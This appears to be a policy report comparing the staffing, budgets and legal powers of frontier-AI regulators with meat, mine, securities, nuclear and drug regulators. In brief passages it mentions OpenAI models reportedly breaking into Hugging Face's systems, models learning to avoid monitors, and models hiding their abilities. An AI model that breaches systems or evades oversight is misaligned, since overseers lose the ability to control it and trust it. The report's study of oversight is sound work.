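Governments already employ some people who can test frontier models and question the companies that make them. In Europe they work for the EU AI Office, in Britain for the AI Security Institute, and in the United States for a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. The US centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). California and New York rely on state departments to enforce their own laws.

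| Body | Total staff | Staff on frontier models | Budget | Legal powers | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 | Over 40 on safety, 71 with the compliance unit | €46.5 million | Demand information and access, fine, restrict or recall models | About a dozen with systemic-risk models, plus smaller providers |
| US CAISSI | Perhaps 22 to 33, judging by its budget | Most of them | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None | Companies that agree |
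| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025 | About 90 technical staff | About $80 million a year | None as of July 2025 | Companies that agree |
| California (SB 53) | – | – | – | Require disclosure and incident reports, seek penalties | 5 to 8 |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | – | – | Developers share the cost | Require registration, risk summaries and incident reports | Probably about as many |

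A dash marks a missing figure.

### Europe's enforcement team

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the European Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Six months after the opening, Voss counted about 85 staff, with only about 30 of them working on the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024).

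The office did pass 140 staff, but only about two years later. In 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 of the 140 worked in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit.

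The safety unit shares enforcement with a unit for regulation and compliance. Together they employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 contract posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil (2026) reported 38 extra people on 31 July in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and these may be the same posts.

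Dividing the AI Office's 71 people among a dozen developers would give about six each, as many as METR has at Anthropic, but the office's staff have far more to do. The office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed its code of practice, more than twice the number that Epoch AI had found above the systemic-risk threshold. A recent reform also made the office responsible for many AI products built by the same company as their underlying model. The number of staff per frontier developer is therefore probably well below six.

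*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice have called for a much larger office, with 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. It also notes that METR alone employs 30 people to study a fairly narrow set of risks.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, because it thought the office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to help. With today's dozen developers, 160 staff would be about 13 per developer, close to the size of the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks. If 30 developers have passed the EU's threshold by 2030, there would be about five per developer,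 slightly fewer than now.

### Powers without staff, and staff without powers

The AI Office has strong formal powers, of which Christoph describes three in order of increasing severity. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, officials can demand technical documents and other information from a developer. If the answers aren't enough, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets them evaluate the model themselves or appoint outside experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets them order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

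The office began with the mildest of these powers. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

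Checking every developer's answers to a questionnaire takes much more work than sending it out, so a small office has to choose whose answers to check. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that signed the code, and that others can expect more requests for information. Meta is the best-known company that hasn't signed. Treating signatories differently saves staff time, as sorting firms does in Harrington's model, but signing a code is weak evidence that a company's models are safe.

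Britain has the opposite problem. Transformer reported that the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about 250 employees by August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK still did not regulate the development of frontier models, although the government elected in 2024 had promised to. The institute can learn a great deal from companies that cooperate, but it has no legal remedy if a company refuses to share a model or ignores a bad result.

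The leading American companies have cooperated fairly well, agreeing to let both the British and American institutes test models before release. But companies can choose which agencies to help. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, the American agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it, according to the think tank IFP, and more staff would not have solved that problem.

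A regulator can probably hire staff more easily than it can gain legal powers. The AI Office grew by more than half between late 2024 and 2026, while Britain's promised law had not appeared a year after the election. A few dozen officials with the right to see internal documents can also ask outside experts for help, but hundreds of experts without that right may never learn which documents to ask for.

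The state offices' powers mainly concern information. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties. New York's office, part of its Department of Financial Services, will also collect regular risk summaries. Neither law lets officials demand a model for testing. A state official who doubted a developer's account of its own tests would have to rely on documents, employees who come forward, or another body's results.

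### The American testing centre

CAISI has few staff and cannot compel developers to give it access. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts the money available in 2026 at about $15 million, because the centre also had a loan from a government technology fund.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other internal costs, and allows extra for overheads, contractors and computing. On those assumptions, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, enough for about 60. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million, enough for about 185 people, to do everything assigned to it in the government's AI plan. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill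 to make the centre permanent, has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Besides its funding problems, the centre has had unstable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency has been acting director since (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Their move would be a serious loss of experience for an organisation of perhaps 30 people, even if they keep working on AI.

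The centre has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Some hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. Critics worry that officials could soften or hide findings that embarrass the industry. The centre can't order companies to do anything, so publishing results was one of its few ways to put pressure on them.

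### A test with a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI suggested that the law should require the centre to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release, and the law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If the centre missed it because it lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that such a requirement binds developers only as far as the centre can finish its tests. The requirement would therefore be weakest when the centre had the most testing to do. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by starting the requirement only once the centre has enough expertise and staff. But a centre that has enough staff at the start may not have enough two years later.

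The number of evaluations a centre can finish in a year can overstate its ability to handle models that arrive together. Suppose it has 24 testers, each evaluation takes four of them six weeks, and the deadline is also six weeks. The centre can evaluate six models at a time, or about 50 a year, which is far more than the 15 or so new models a year that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier. But if eight developers submit models in the same week, the centre must either leave two untested or test all eight less thoroughly. Such a rush is quite likely because developers often release models in response to one another. A developer that expected a bad result could also wait for a busy week to submit its model.

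Khan suggests a limited extension when the centre misses its deadline, instead of automatic permission, which would leave the public bearing the risk of an untested model whenever the centre had too few testers. Developers would lose sales during an extension, so they would have a reason to support a larger budget for the centre. However, an underfunded centre could hold up harmless models, and a government could cut its budget to delay companies it disliked.

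The same month, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would give the centre real authority, but mistakes by hurried testers would do more harm, whether they blocked a safe model or cleared a dangerous one.

The small number of leading developers also affects who should do the testing. OpenAI wants the centre to certify private assessors as well as run its own evaluations. Khan replies that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work to do themselves, and it is hard to argue that this is the case with only about five leading developers. Government testers would not depend on the companies for income and could use classified information more easily. The centre would still have to recruit them, and Khan thinks the cost of experts would limit it more than the cost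 of computing power.

### Why experts are hard to hire

AI companies pay several times what governments do. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The highest ordinary salary for an American civil servant in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, the figure IFP used in its estimates. A $1 million package is about five times that, and more than eight times the top of the European range. IFP's budget would support 185 people, and paying each of them $1 million would cost more than twice that budget.

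Europe's rules make hiring harder still. AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Applications take months, so some candidates accept other jobs before they hear back. Many of the best European researchers have already moved to the United States, or would rather live in London or Paris than Brussels. Applications for the office's chief scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. By August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

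Britain avoided many of these problems. The AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and skip much of the usual bureaucracy. It has recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The EU's AI Office has also attracted staff from Google and Oxford, despite paying public salaries.

The United States has similar tools, including special pay scales for scientists that let agencies exceed the usual salary limit. A bill before Congress would extend the parent agency's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The centre can also borrow staff from other agencies or take people on secondment from universities and other outside organisations. IFP considers borrowed staff a stopgap that would not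 be enough even for a modest version of the centre. Faster hiring procedures, which OpenAI recommends, would not close the pay gap.

Outside experts can fill some of the remaining gaps. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the American centre. A shared test saves every evaluator the work of designing one, but it doesn't replace people who know how a particular developer makes decisions.

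The best recruits often come from the companies they will oversee, and may want to go back. Khan considers this almost unavoidable because few other people have the right experience, and recommends cooling-off periods and rules that bar officials from decisions about their former employers. With only five leading companies, such rules could exclude a new examiner from a fifth of the work.

Britain's experience is the strongest evidence that regulators can hire quickly. Its institute did not exist at the start of 2023 but had about 90 technical staff by mid-2025, enough to give each of five developers a team as large as the Federal Reserve's. It is less clear that every government could do the same at once, because governments sometimes hire from each other. At least two people left the European AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

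## How other regulators cover hundreds or thousands of firms

Several American agencies each oversee far more sites than the number of frontier AI developers in any forecast, and one inspects thousands of plants every day. Their experience tests the claim that nobody could closely oversee hundreds of developers.

### Daily inspection in meat and poultry plants

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has inspectors at about 7,100 meat, poultry and egg plants. It had 7,259 permanent field staff in September 2025, or roughly one per plant, although a big slaughterhouse needs many inspectors and one inspector may visit several small plants in a day. USDA's appropriation for food safety inspection was $1.2 billion.

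In slaughterhouses, inspectors examine animals before and after slaughter. In 2025 they examined 160 million livestock and 9.9 billion birds. In other plants they mostly check that the company follows its own written plan for controlling hazards, for instance by reading cooking temperature records or checking that slicing machines are clean. Inspectors carried out 8.1 million food safety checks in 2025, about three a day per plant. USDA laboratories also tested about 88,500 samples, because inspectors can't see bacteria.

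The agency can staff this work because it can train people to do it. Inspectors who check plants' compliance must complete a classroom course, and mentors then help them apply it on the job, according to the *Constituent Update* (2026) from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service. The agency's average salary was about $79,000 in 2025, less than half the top of the ordinary civil service scale in Washington.

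Daily visits don't catch everything. In 2024 a listeria outbreak from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia killed ten people. Inspectors had recorded dozens of violations there over the previous year, just as the people on site at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank had seen signs of trouble. USDA then trained about 6,000 inspectors in listeria prevention and gave them a weekly questionnaire for plants that make ready-to-eat food. By the end of 2025 they had filled it in about 94,000 times.

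Inspectors could apply what they learned from one plant's failure to thousands of others because the plants share a hazard. AI developers share some hazards too, but the weakness METR found at Anthropic was hard to see without knowing that company's infrastructure. A standard questionnaire would probably not have revealed it.

### Mine visits fixed by law

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every active underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Its inspectors look for hazards, sample the air for dust and methane, and require the operator to fix what they find. MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists about 950 coal mines and 11,800 other mines. For 2026 the agency has 1,213 enforcement staff and $265.8 million, and expects to carry out about 20,000 of the required inspections.

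Coal mines get much more attention than the legal minimum suggests. MSHA's plan for 2027 assigns 642 enforcement staff to coal mines and 525 to all other mines, or about two people for every three coal mines and one for every 22 other mines.

A legal minimum number of inspections makes it harder for an agency to cut them quietly, but it doesn't ensure that the agency has enough inspectors. MSHA's total staff fell from 2,152 in 2017 to 1,635 in 2026 while its budget stayed nearly flat. Writing on behalf of miners with black lung disease, the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026) reported that inspectors were working overtime to complete the required visits and that the number of inspections had dropped by 5%.

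An agency under this kind of pressure can also report meeting its target without inspecting every site. MSHA reports that it completed 100% of the required inspections in 2025, but the figure excludes visits when the mine was idle or the operator refused entry. MSHA had also changed its requirements for mines that inspectors couldn't enter at first. As a result, 176 mines went without an inspection for at least two years in a row, according to an inspector general's finding reported by Mining Connection.

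Inspectors can miss a hazard even when they complete a visit. In 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. Claims Journal's *More Than Half of Federal Mine Inspectors Off the Job Due to Shutdown* (2013) notes that lapses by the federal mine safety agency contributed to the disaster. The mine's guards had also radioed warnings when inspectors arrived. An AI company could probably hide a bad practice more easily than a mine operator could, since changing a software setting takes less time than clearing coal dust from a tunnel.

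### Investment advisers and the odds of an examination

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees about 40,000 entities, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2026). They include investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's savings or advise on them. The Office lists stretching the SEC's resources across all these entities as a continuing challenge.

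SEC staff examined 2,362 advisers in the 2023 financial year, about 15% of the total, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC*. That implies about 15,700 advisers, each examined every six or seven years on average. Under the formula for deterrence by fines, a fine must be nearly seven times the gain if the chance of detection is 15%.

The SEC continues to focus its examinations on new advisers and those it has never examined, according to Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). Examiners check whether an adviser meets its duties to clients, has a compliance programme that works, and follows particular rules, such as those on protecting customers' data.

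The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) wrote that the SEC had predicted a significant fall in the share of advisers it would examine. The firm expected more examinations by correspondence. For 2027, the SEC has asked for $468.5 million for all its examinations, including those of brokers and other firms. That is less than in 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026).

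The best-known failure of SEC examinations is the Bernard Madoff case. The agency examined his firm three times and investigated it twice without discovering that his investment business was a fraud. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, its victims suffered badly, but a court-appointed trustee has since recovered most of the money they put in. A regulator can tolerate missing some frauds for years if it can later undo part of the damage.

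### One agency with two systems

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but it inspects hospitals, universities and industrial users of radioactive material only periodically. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2800* (2023), each licence has a priority code equal to the number of years between routine inspections, from one for the most hazardous uses to five for the least. The NRC can lengthen the interval for good performance or shorten it for bad. A single inspector usually carries out the inspection, watching people work, taking radiation measurements, interviewing staff and reading records. Incidents and allegations take precedence over the routine schedule.

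The agency plans about 434 routine inspections of these users for 2027, with 44 oversight staff and $12.9 million, according to NRC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. It is directly responsible for 1,824 licences, so it would reach about a quarter of them.

States oversee 14,916 of the 16,740 licences in the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026). They do so by agreement with the NRC, which periodically reviews their programmes. Dividing the work by state suits hospitals, because each one is in a particular state. It would help less with frontier AI, because California and New York would mostly be overseeing the same few companies.

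| Regulator | Sites, firms or licences | Staff | Routine inspections | Yearly budget for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDA: meat, poultry and egg plants | 7,100 | 7,259 | Daily | $171,000 |
| MSHA: mines | 12,750 | 1,213 | At least two or four a year | $21,000 |
| SEC: investment advisers | About 15,700 | – | About 15% of firms a year | – |
| NRC: users of radioactive material | 1,824 | 44 | Every one to five years | $7,000 |

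The dashes are there because the SEC's examiners also cover other kinds of firm.

At $300,000 per specialist, a team of 15 for one AI developer would cost $4.5 million a year, about 26 times what USDA spends per plant. These agencies cover thousands of sites by giving each one a far cheaper kind of supervision than Wills has in mind, so their example doesn't refute the argument from monitoring capacity.

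### Sorting AI developers by risk

The NRC's two systems suggest a compromise for AI. Suppose a regulator had 200 developers to oversee. It might assign 15 specialists to each of the five most advanced and two to each of the next twenty, enough for short visits twice a year. For the remaining 175, one specialist per ten developers could read their reports and test a few of their models. This would take about 133 specialists, compared with 3,000 if every developer had a team of 15.

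Hundreds of developers look manageable if the regulator sorts them correctly by risk. Sorting is fairly easy for the NRC, because its priority codes depend on what the licence allows the user to do, and a hospital's radiation source doesn't become much stronger between inspections. But an AI developer in the lowest-risk group could become much more dangerous with one new training method. Moving it to a higher group would also take time, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found when the bank grew into the Fed's programme for larger banks.

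### China's checks on generative AI services

China already checks hundreds of AI services before they launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, including 238 filed that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Some companies have filed several services, so the number of developers is smaller.

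The company does most of the checking itself or hires someone to do it. A 2024 technical standard requires it to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and put a random 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. People must check at least 4,000 items of the training data by hand. Provincial officials then review the paperwork and try out the service before passing the file to Beijing. The authorities publish little about how many officials do this or how long they spend on each service.

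Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might say. Threats to state power and national unity come first, followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard mentions models that deceive people or copy themselves as a long-term concern, but sets no test for either. Companies don't need to file models they use only internally.

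An application built on a model that has already been through the process usually needs only a simpler local registration, so officials don't have to examine the same model repeatedly.

China's system is good evidence that a government can put hundreds of AI services through a standard test. It is much weaker evidence that a government can oversee that many closely, because officials learn little about how each company makes decisions or what its unreleased models can do. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions on making a pathogen.

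### Automated surveillance of share trading

Regulators can monitor far more activity with software than with inspectors, if the data arrive in the right form. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its software processes records of orders and trades in the US stock and options markets, often hundreds of billions of records a day.

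Brokers and exchanges must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in a common format, with precise times and codes that link each order to a customer. Software then searches these reports for known patterns of misconduct, and people investigate anything suspicious it finds. One such pattern is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price, trades on the other side, and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them.

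To do the same, an AI regulator would need every developer to report the same events in the same way. Useful records might include the start and size of each training run, a unique identifier for each version of a model, the results of agreed safety tests, changes to what internal agents may do, and every alert from the systems that monitor those agents. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as an alert, because the regulator could not meaningfully compare totals if one company recorded every blocked command and another recorded only confirmed misbehaviour.

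Even with perfect formats, two difficulties would remain. First, a trade involves a buyer, a seller and usually an exchange, so a missing or false report tends to conflict with someone else's, but an AI company is the only source for much of what happens inside it. Second, FINRA's software looks for known tricks, while some of the behaviour that worries AI researchers may not have a known pattern yet. If alerts suddenly fell, someone who knows the system would have to find out whether the model had become safer or had learned to avoid the monitor.

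### Could AI make oversight cheaper?

AI tools might reduce the number of experts a regulator needs for each developer. MSHA is working on software that uses decades of inspection records to predict which mines are most dangerous, and on headsets that alert inspectors to hazards as they walk through a mine. Regulators of AI developers could similarly use AI to read thousands of internal documents, compare a company's promises with its records, or run safety tests overnight.

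The savings depend on how much of the work the tools can take over. If a team of 15 spends 60% of its time reading and testing, and AI cuts that part by three quarters, the regulator still needs about eight people. Even if the tools did all the reading and testing, it would need six people to interview staff, weigh the evidence and argue with the company. Halving the staff per developer would be very valuable, but a regulator that could cover five developers would then be able to cover ten, not hundreds.

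Early experience with AI-assisted investigations is mixed. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. The agents made a bigger investigation possible, but people still had to decide which results to trust. Regulators would also have to worry about using a model to examine the company that made it. Developers are using AI to speed up their own research, so the amount of work to oversee may grow as fast as the tools for overseeing it improve.

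### Which checks can reach hundreds of developers

Meat and mine inspectors succeed at scale largely because their agencies can write down what to look for and teach it to new recruits. Parts of AI oversight can be taught the same way. An ordinary inspector with a few months' training could check whether a developer had reported incidents on time, run the tests it promised, and limited who can copy a model's weights. A regulator could probably make these checks at several hundred companies. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, or whether a safety argument is sound, still takes someone nearly as skilled as the company's own researchers.

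The other difference is how much harm a missed violation can do. These agencies' mistakes have cost lives, but an explosion in one mine doesn't damage the others, and the agency can use what it learns to inspect them better. Light oversight of hundreds of AI developers would be defensible for the same reason if none of them could cause a catastrophe. An examination every six or seven years would be far too little for a developer that could.

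## Product approval paid for by user fees

A regulator can judge each product before it goes on sale instead of overseeing the companies that make it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for prescription drugs, and fees from drug companies cover most of the cost. Some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar system for frontier models. If the fee for each new model paid for enough staff to review it, a growing number of developers might not overwhelm the regulator.

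### Why the work depends on submissions

Under product approval, a company has to prove its case for every product, however good the company's record is. The regulator's workload therefore depends on how many products companies submit and how hard each one is to judge.

The applicant also produces most of the evidence. PhRMA, the trade association of the big drug companies, puts the average cost of developing a new medicine at $2.6 billion, in slides from FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). By comparison, FDA spent less than $15 million, or about 43 staff-years, per application in 2025. It spent $1.76 billion on reviewing prescription drugs that year and handled the equivalent of about 119 full applications, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. These per-application figures are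 too high, because the same staff also oversee trials of experimental drugs and review more than 3,300 changes to approved drugs each year.

A staff shortage is also easier to see in drug approval than in bank supervision. Overstretched bank supervisors examine banks less thoroughly, and outsiders may not notice. When drug reviewers are overstretched, new drugs wait longer for approval and their makers lose sales every month. Drug companies therefore have a reason to pay for more reviewers, and they have done so since 1992.

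### Fees in exchange for deadlines

In the 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). Reviews slowed as the agency added safeguards, particularly after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. By the late 1980s a review commonly took more than two years, and overdue applications had piled up. Before 1992, more than 70% of medicines were first approved outside the United States, according to PhRMA's slides.

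The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90% of applications for entirely new drugs within 12 months of submission, or within eight months if the drug has priority. Every year from 2018 to 2023, it met these deadlines at least 85% of the time. If the FDA is late, the drug stays off the market, whereas OpenAI's proposal for AI models would let a developer go ahead.

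A full application with clinical data has cost $4,600,753 since October 2026, and companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The agency can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt.

The FDA sets the application fee by dividing a fifth of the revenue it needs by the number of paying applications it expects. For 2026, that was $311.2 million divided by 66.469, or $4,682,003, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The count isn't a whole number because an application without clinical data counts as half. Yearly product fees supply the other four fifths, which keeps the agency's income fairly steady when the number of applications fluctuates. Paying applications fell from about 79 in 2021 to 45 in 2022, for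 example.

Congress has to renew the system every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate new goals and the funding to meet them. The FDA also meets separately each month with patient and consumer groups. The current agreement contains 42 review deadlines and more than 250 other commitments. It expires in September 2027, and the government must send Congress its proposals for the next one by 15 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

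### Factories and unfilled posts

The FDA still has to keep track of sites as well as products, because a badly run factory can spoil a good drug. Makers of generic drugs, cheaper copies of existing medicines, pay fees for applications, factories and each company, and part of the money funds inspections. Lachman Consultants' *GDUFA Fees Announced for FY 2027* (2026) gives figures that add up to 1,488 fee-paying facilities, 1,159 of them abroad. At the rates listed in RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, these facilities should pay about $173 million in 2027.

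A foreign factory pays $15,000 more in user fees than a domestic one. The FDA wants to raise the difference to $25,000 starting in fiscal year 2028, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s GDUFA IV commitment letter supports onshoring of generic drug manufacturing*. That would bring in about $12 million more a year if the number of foreign sites stayed the same.

Fees have not protected the FDA from staffing problems. In April 2025 it laid off the policy staff of its generic-drug office, then arranged for them to return, according to Citeline's *Generic Drug User Fee Projections Complicated By Shifting Personnel Costs*. Total staff time on prescription drugs rose by 3% that financial year, but most of the increase was at headquarters and in the centre that reviews vaccines and other biological products. Staff time fell slightly in the main drug review centre and dropped from 169 staff-years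 to 139 in the inspection office.

A lack of money probably did not cause the FDA's hiring shortfall. The agency ended the 2025 financial year with $414 million in unspent prescription-drug fees, up from $297 million a year earlier. Its main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle a growing workload.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Deadlines can also pressure reviewers to finish before they are ready. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They checked which drugs later had severe safety problems, meaning the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

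KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a study of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that an FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, few other drugs would be left to compare them with. But in Carpenter's data fewer than a third of approvals fell in those two months, so the two sides also disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group.

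Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, though he said the FDA's records had missed many too. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap remained, but those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, and a handful of corrections had cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three.

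*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), found that decisions pile up before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged that analysis. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also replied to the 2008 study.

The claim that approvals pile up just before deadlines is credible. The effect on safety is plausible but uncertain, because the drugs that reviewers finish at the last minute may be the hard cases, which would have more safety problems later under any timetable. An AI regulator could reduce the risk by letting reviewers extend a deadline when they find something worrying, much as Khan suggests for a testing centre with too few staff.

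### Whether fees make the agency dependent on industry

Fees paid for 7% of the drug review programme in 1993 and 77% in 2025. Critics worry that an agency that gets this much of its funding from industry will treat companies as its customers, particularly when the companies also help negotiate its goals.

The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) answers that fees add to public funding instead of replacing it, and that they don't change safety standards. The first claim is largely true. By law, the FDA may spend the fees only if public spending on drug reviews stays at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and public spending was $399 million, 39% higher.

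This rule protects public funding but also makes budget cuts more damaging. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) warned that cuts could force the FDA to return fees. At the 2025 figures, public spending on reviews would have to fall by about 28% to reach the minimum.

A company owes its fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and prompt rejections and prompt approvals both meet the deadline. The system therefore rewards speed more directly than leniency. Congress has tied renewal of the fees to the FDA's record on deadlines, so the agency has a strong reason not to be late. Rejections also bring political pressure. Citeline reports that the House Appropriations Committee wanted to know whether the FDA could have resolved more problems during the first review instead of rejecting applications.

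Dependence on user fees would probably be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than for the FDA, because few developers would be paying. The FDA spreads the cost of its reviews across thousands of drug products, so no single company's fees matter very much. If five developers paid for most of an AI regulator's budget, each would supply about a fifth of the fees and have a large say in the next fee negotiation.

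### A fee for each AI model

Suppose an AI regulator charged $5 million for each frontier model. If a reviewer costs $350,000 a year, as IFP assumed for staff at the American testing centre, the fees would pay for about 14 reviewers for a year for each model.

| Models submitted a year | Fee income | Reviewers funded | Reviewers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $40 million | 114 | 14 |
| 15 | $75 million | 214 | 14 |
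| 50 | $250 million | 714 | 14 |
| 150 | $750 million | 2,143 | 14 |

Kumar and Manning forecast that roughly fifteen models will be released near the frontier each year. Fees from that many models would pay for more staff than the 185 or so that IFP recommended for the centre, and each model would have nearly as many reviewers as the Federal Reserve assigned to a large bank.

Fees would fund the same number of reviewers per model however many models arrive, but they would not solve the shortage of experts. The FDA has struggled to fill far fewer than 2,143 posts. If reviewers had to be paid nearly as much as AI company staff, at a cost of $1 million each, the same fee would fund only five per model. Tripling the fee to $15 million would restore the original staffing. Large developers could easily afford that, but small ones would need a waiver.

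A regulator could not safely depend on submission fees alone. If submissions fell from 15 one year to 8 the next, it would lose almost half its income and might have to dismiss people it had spent years recruiting. A yearly charge for each model in use, like the FDA's product fee, would make its budget steadier.

The timing of drug reviews would be harder to copy for AI. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so models would already be well behind the frontier when they were released after a 12-month review. Developers would press for a deadline of a few weeks, which would make the possible harm from rushed decisions a greater concern than it is for drugs.

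### What reviewers would have to decide

A drug trial has an accepted endpoint, a result that researchers agree to measure in patients, such as whether people who took the drug lived longer than those who didn't. Companies can have the FDA assess a trial's design before it starts. The safety of a frontier model has no comparable endpoint. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, described the science of evaluating AI as in its infancy and noted that even leading developers discover dangerous abilities after release.

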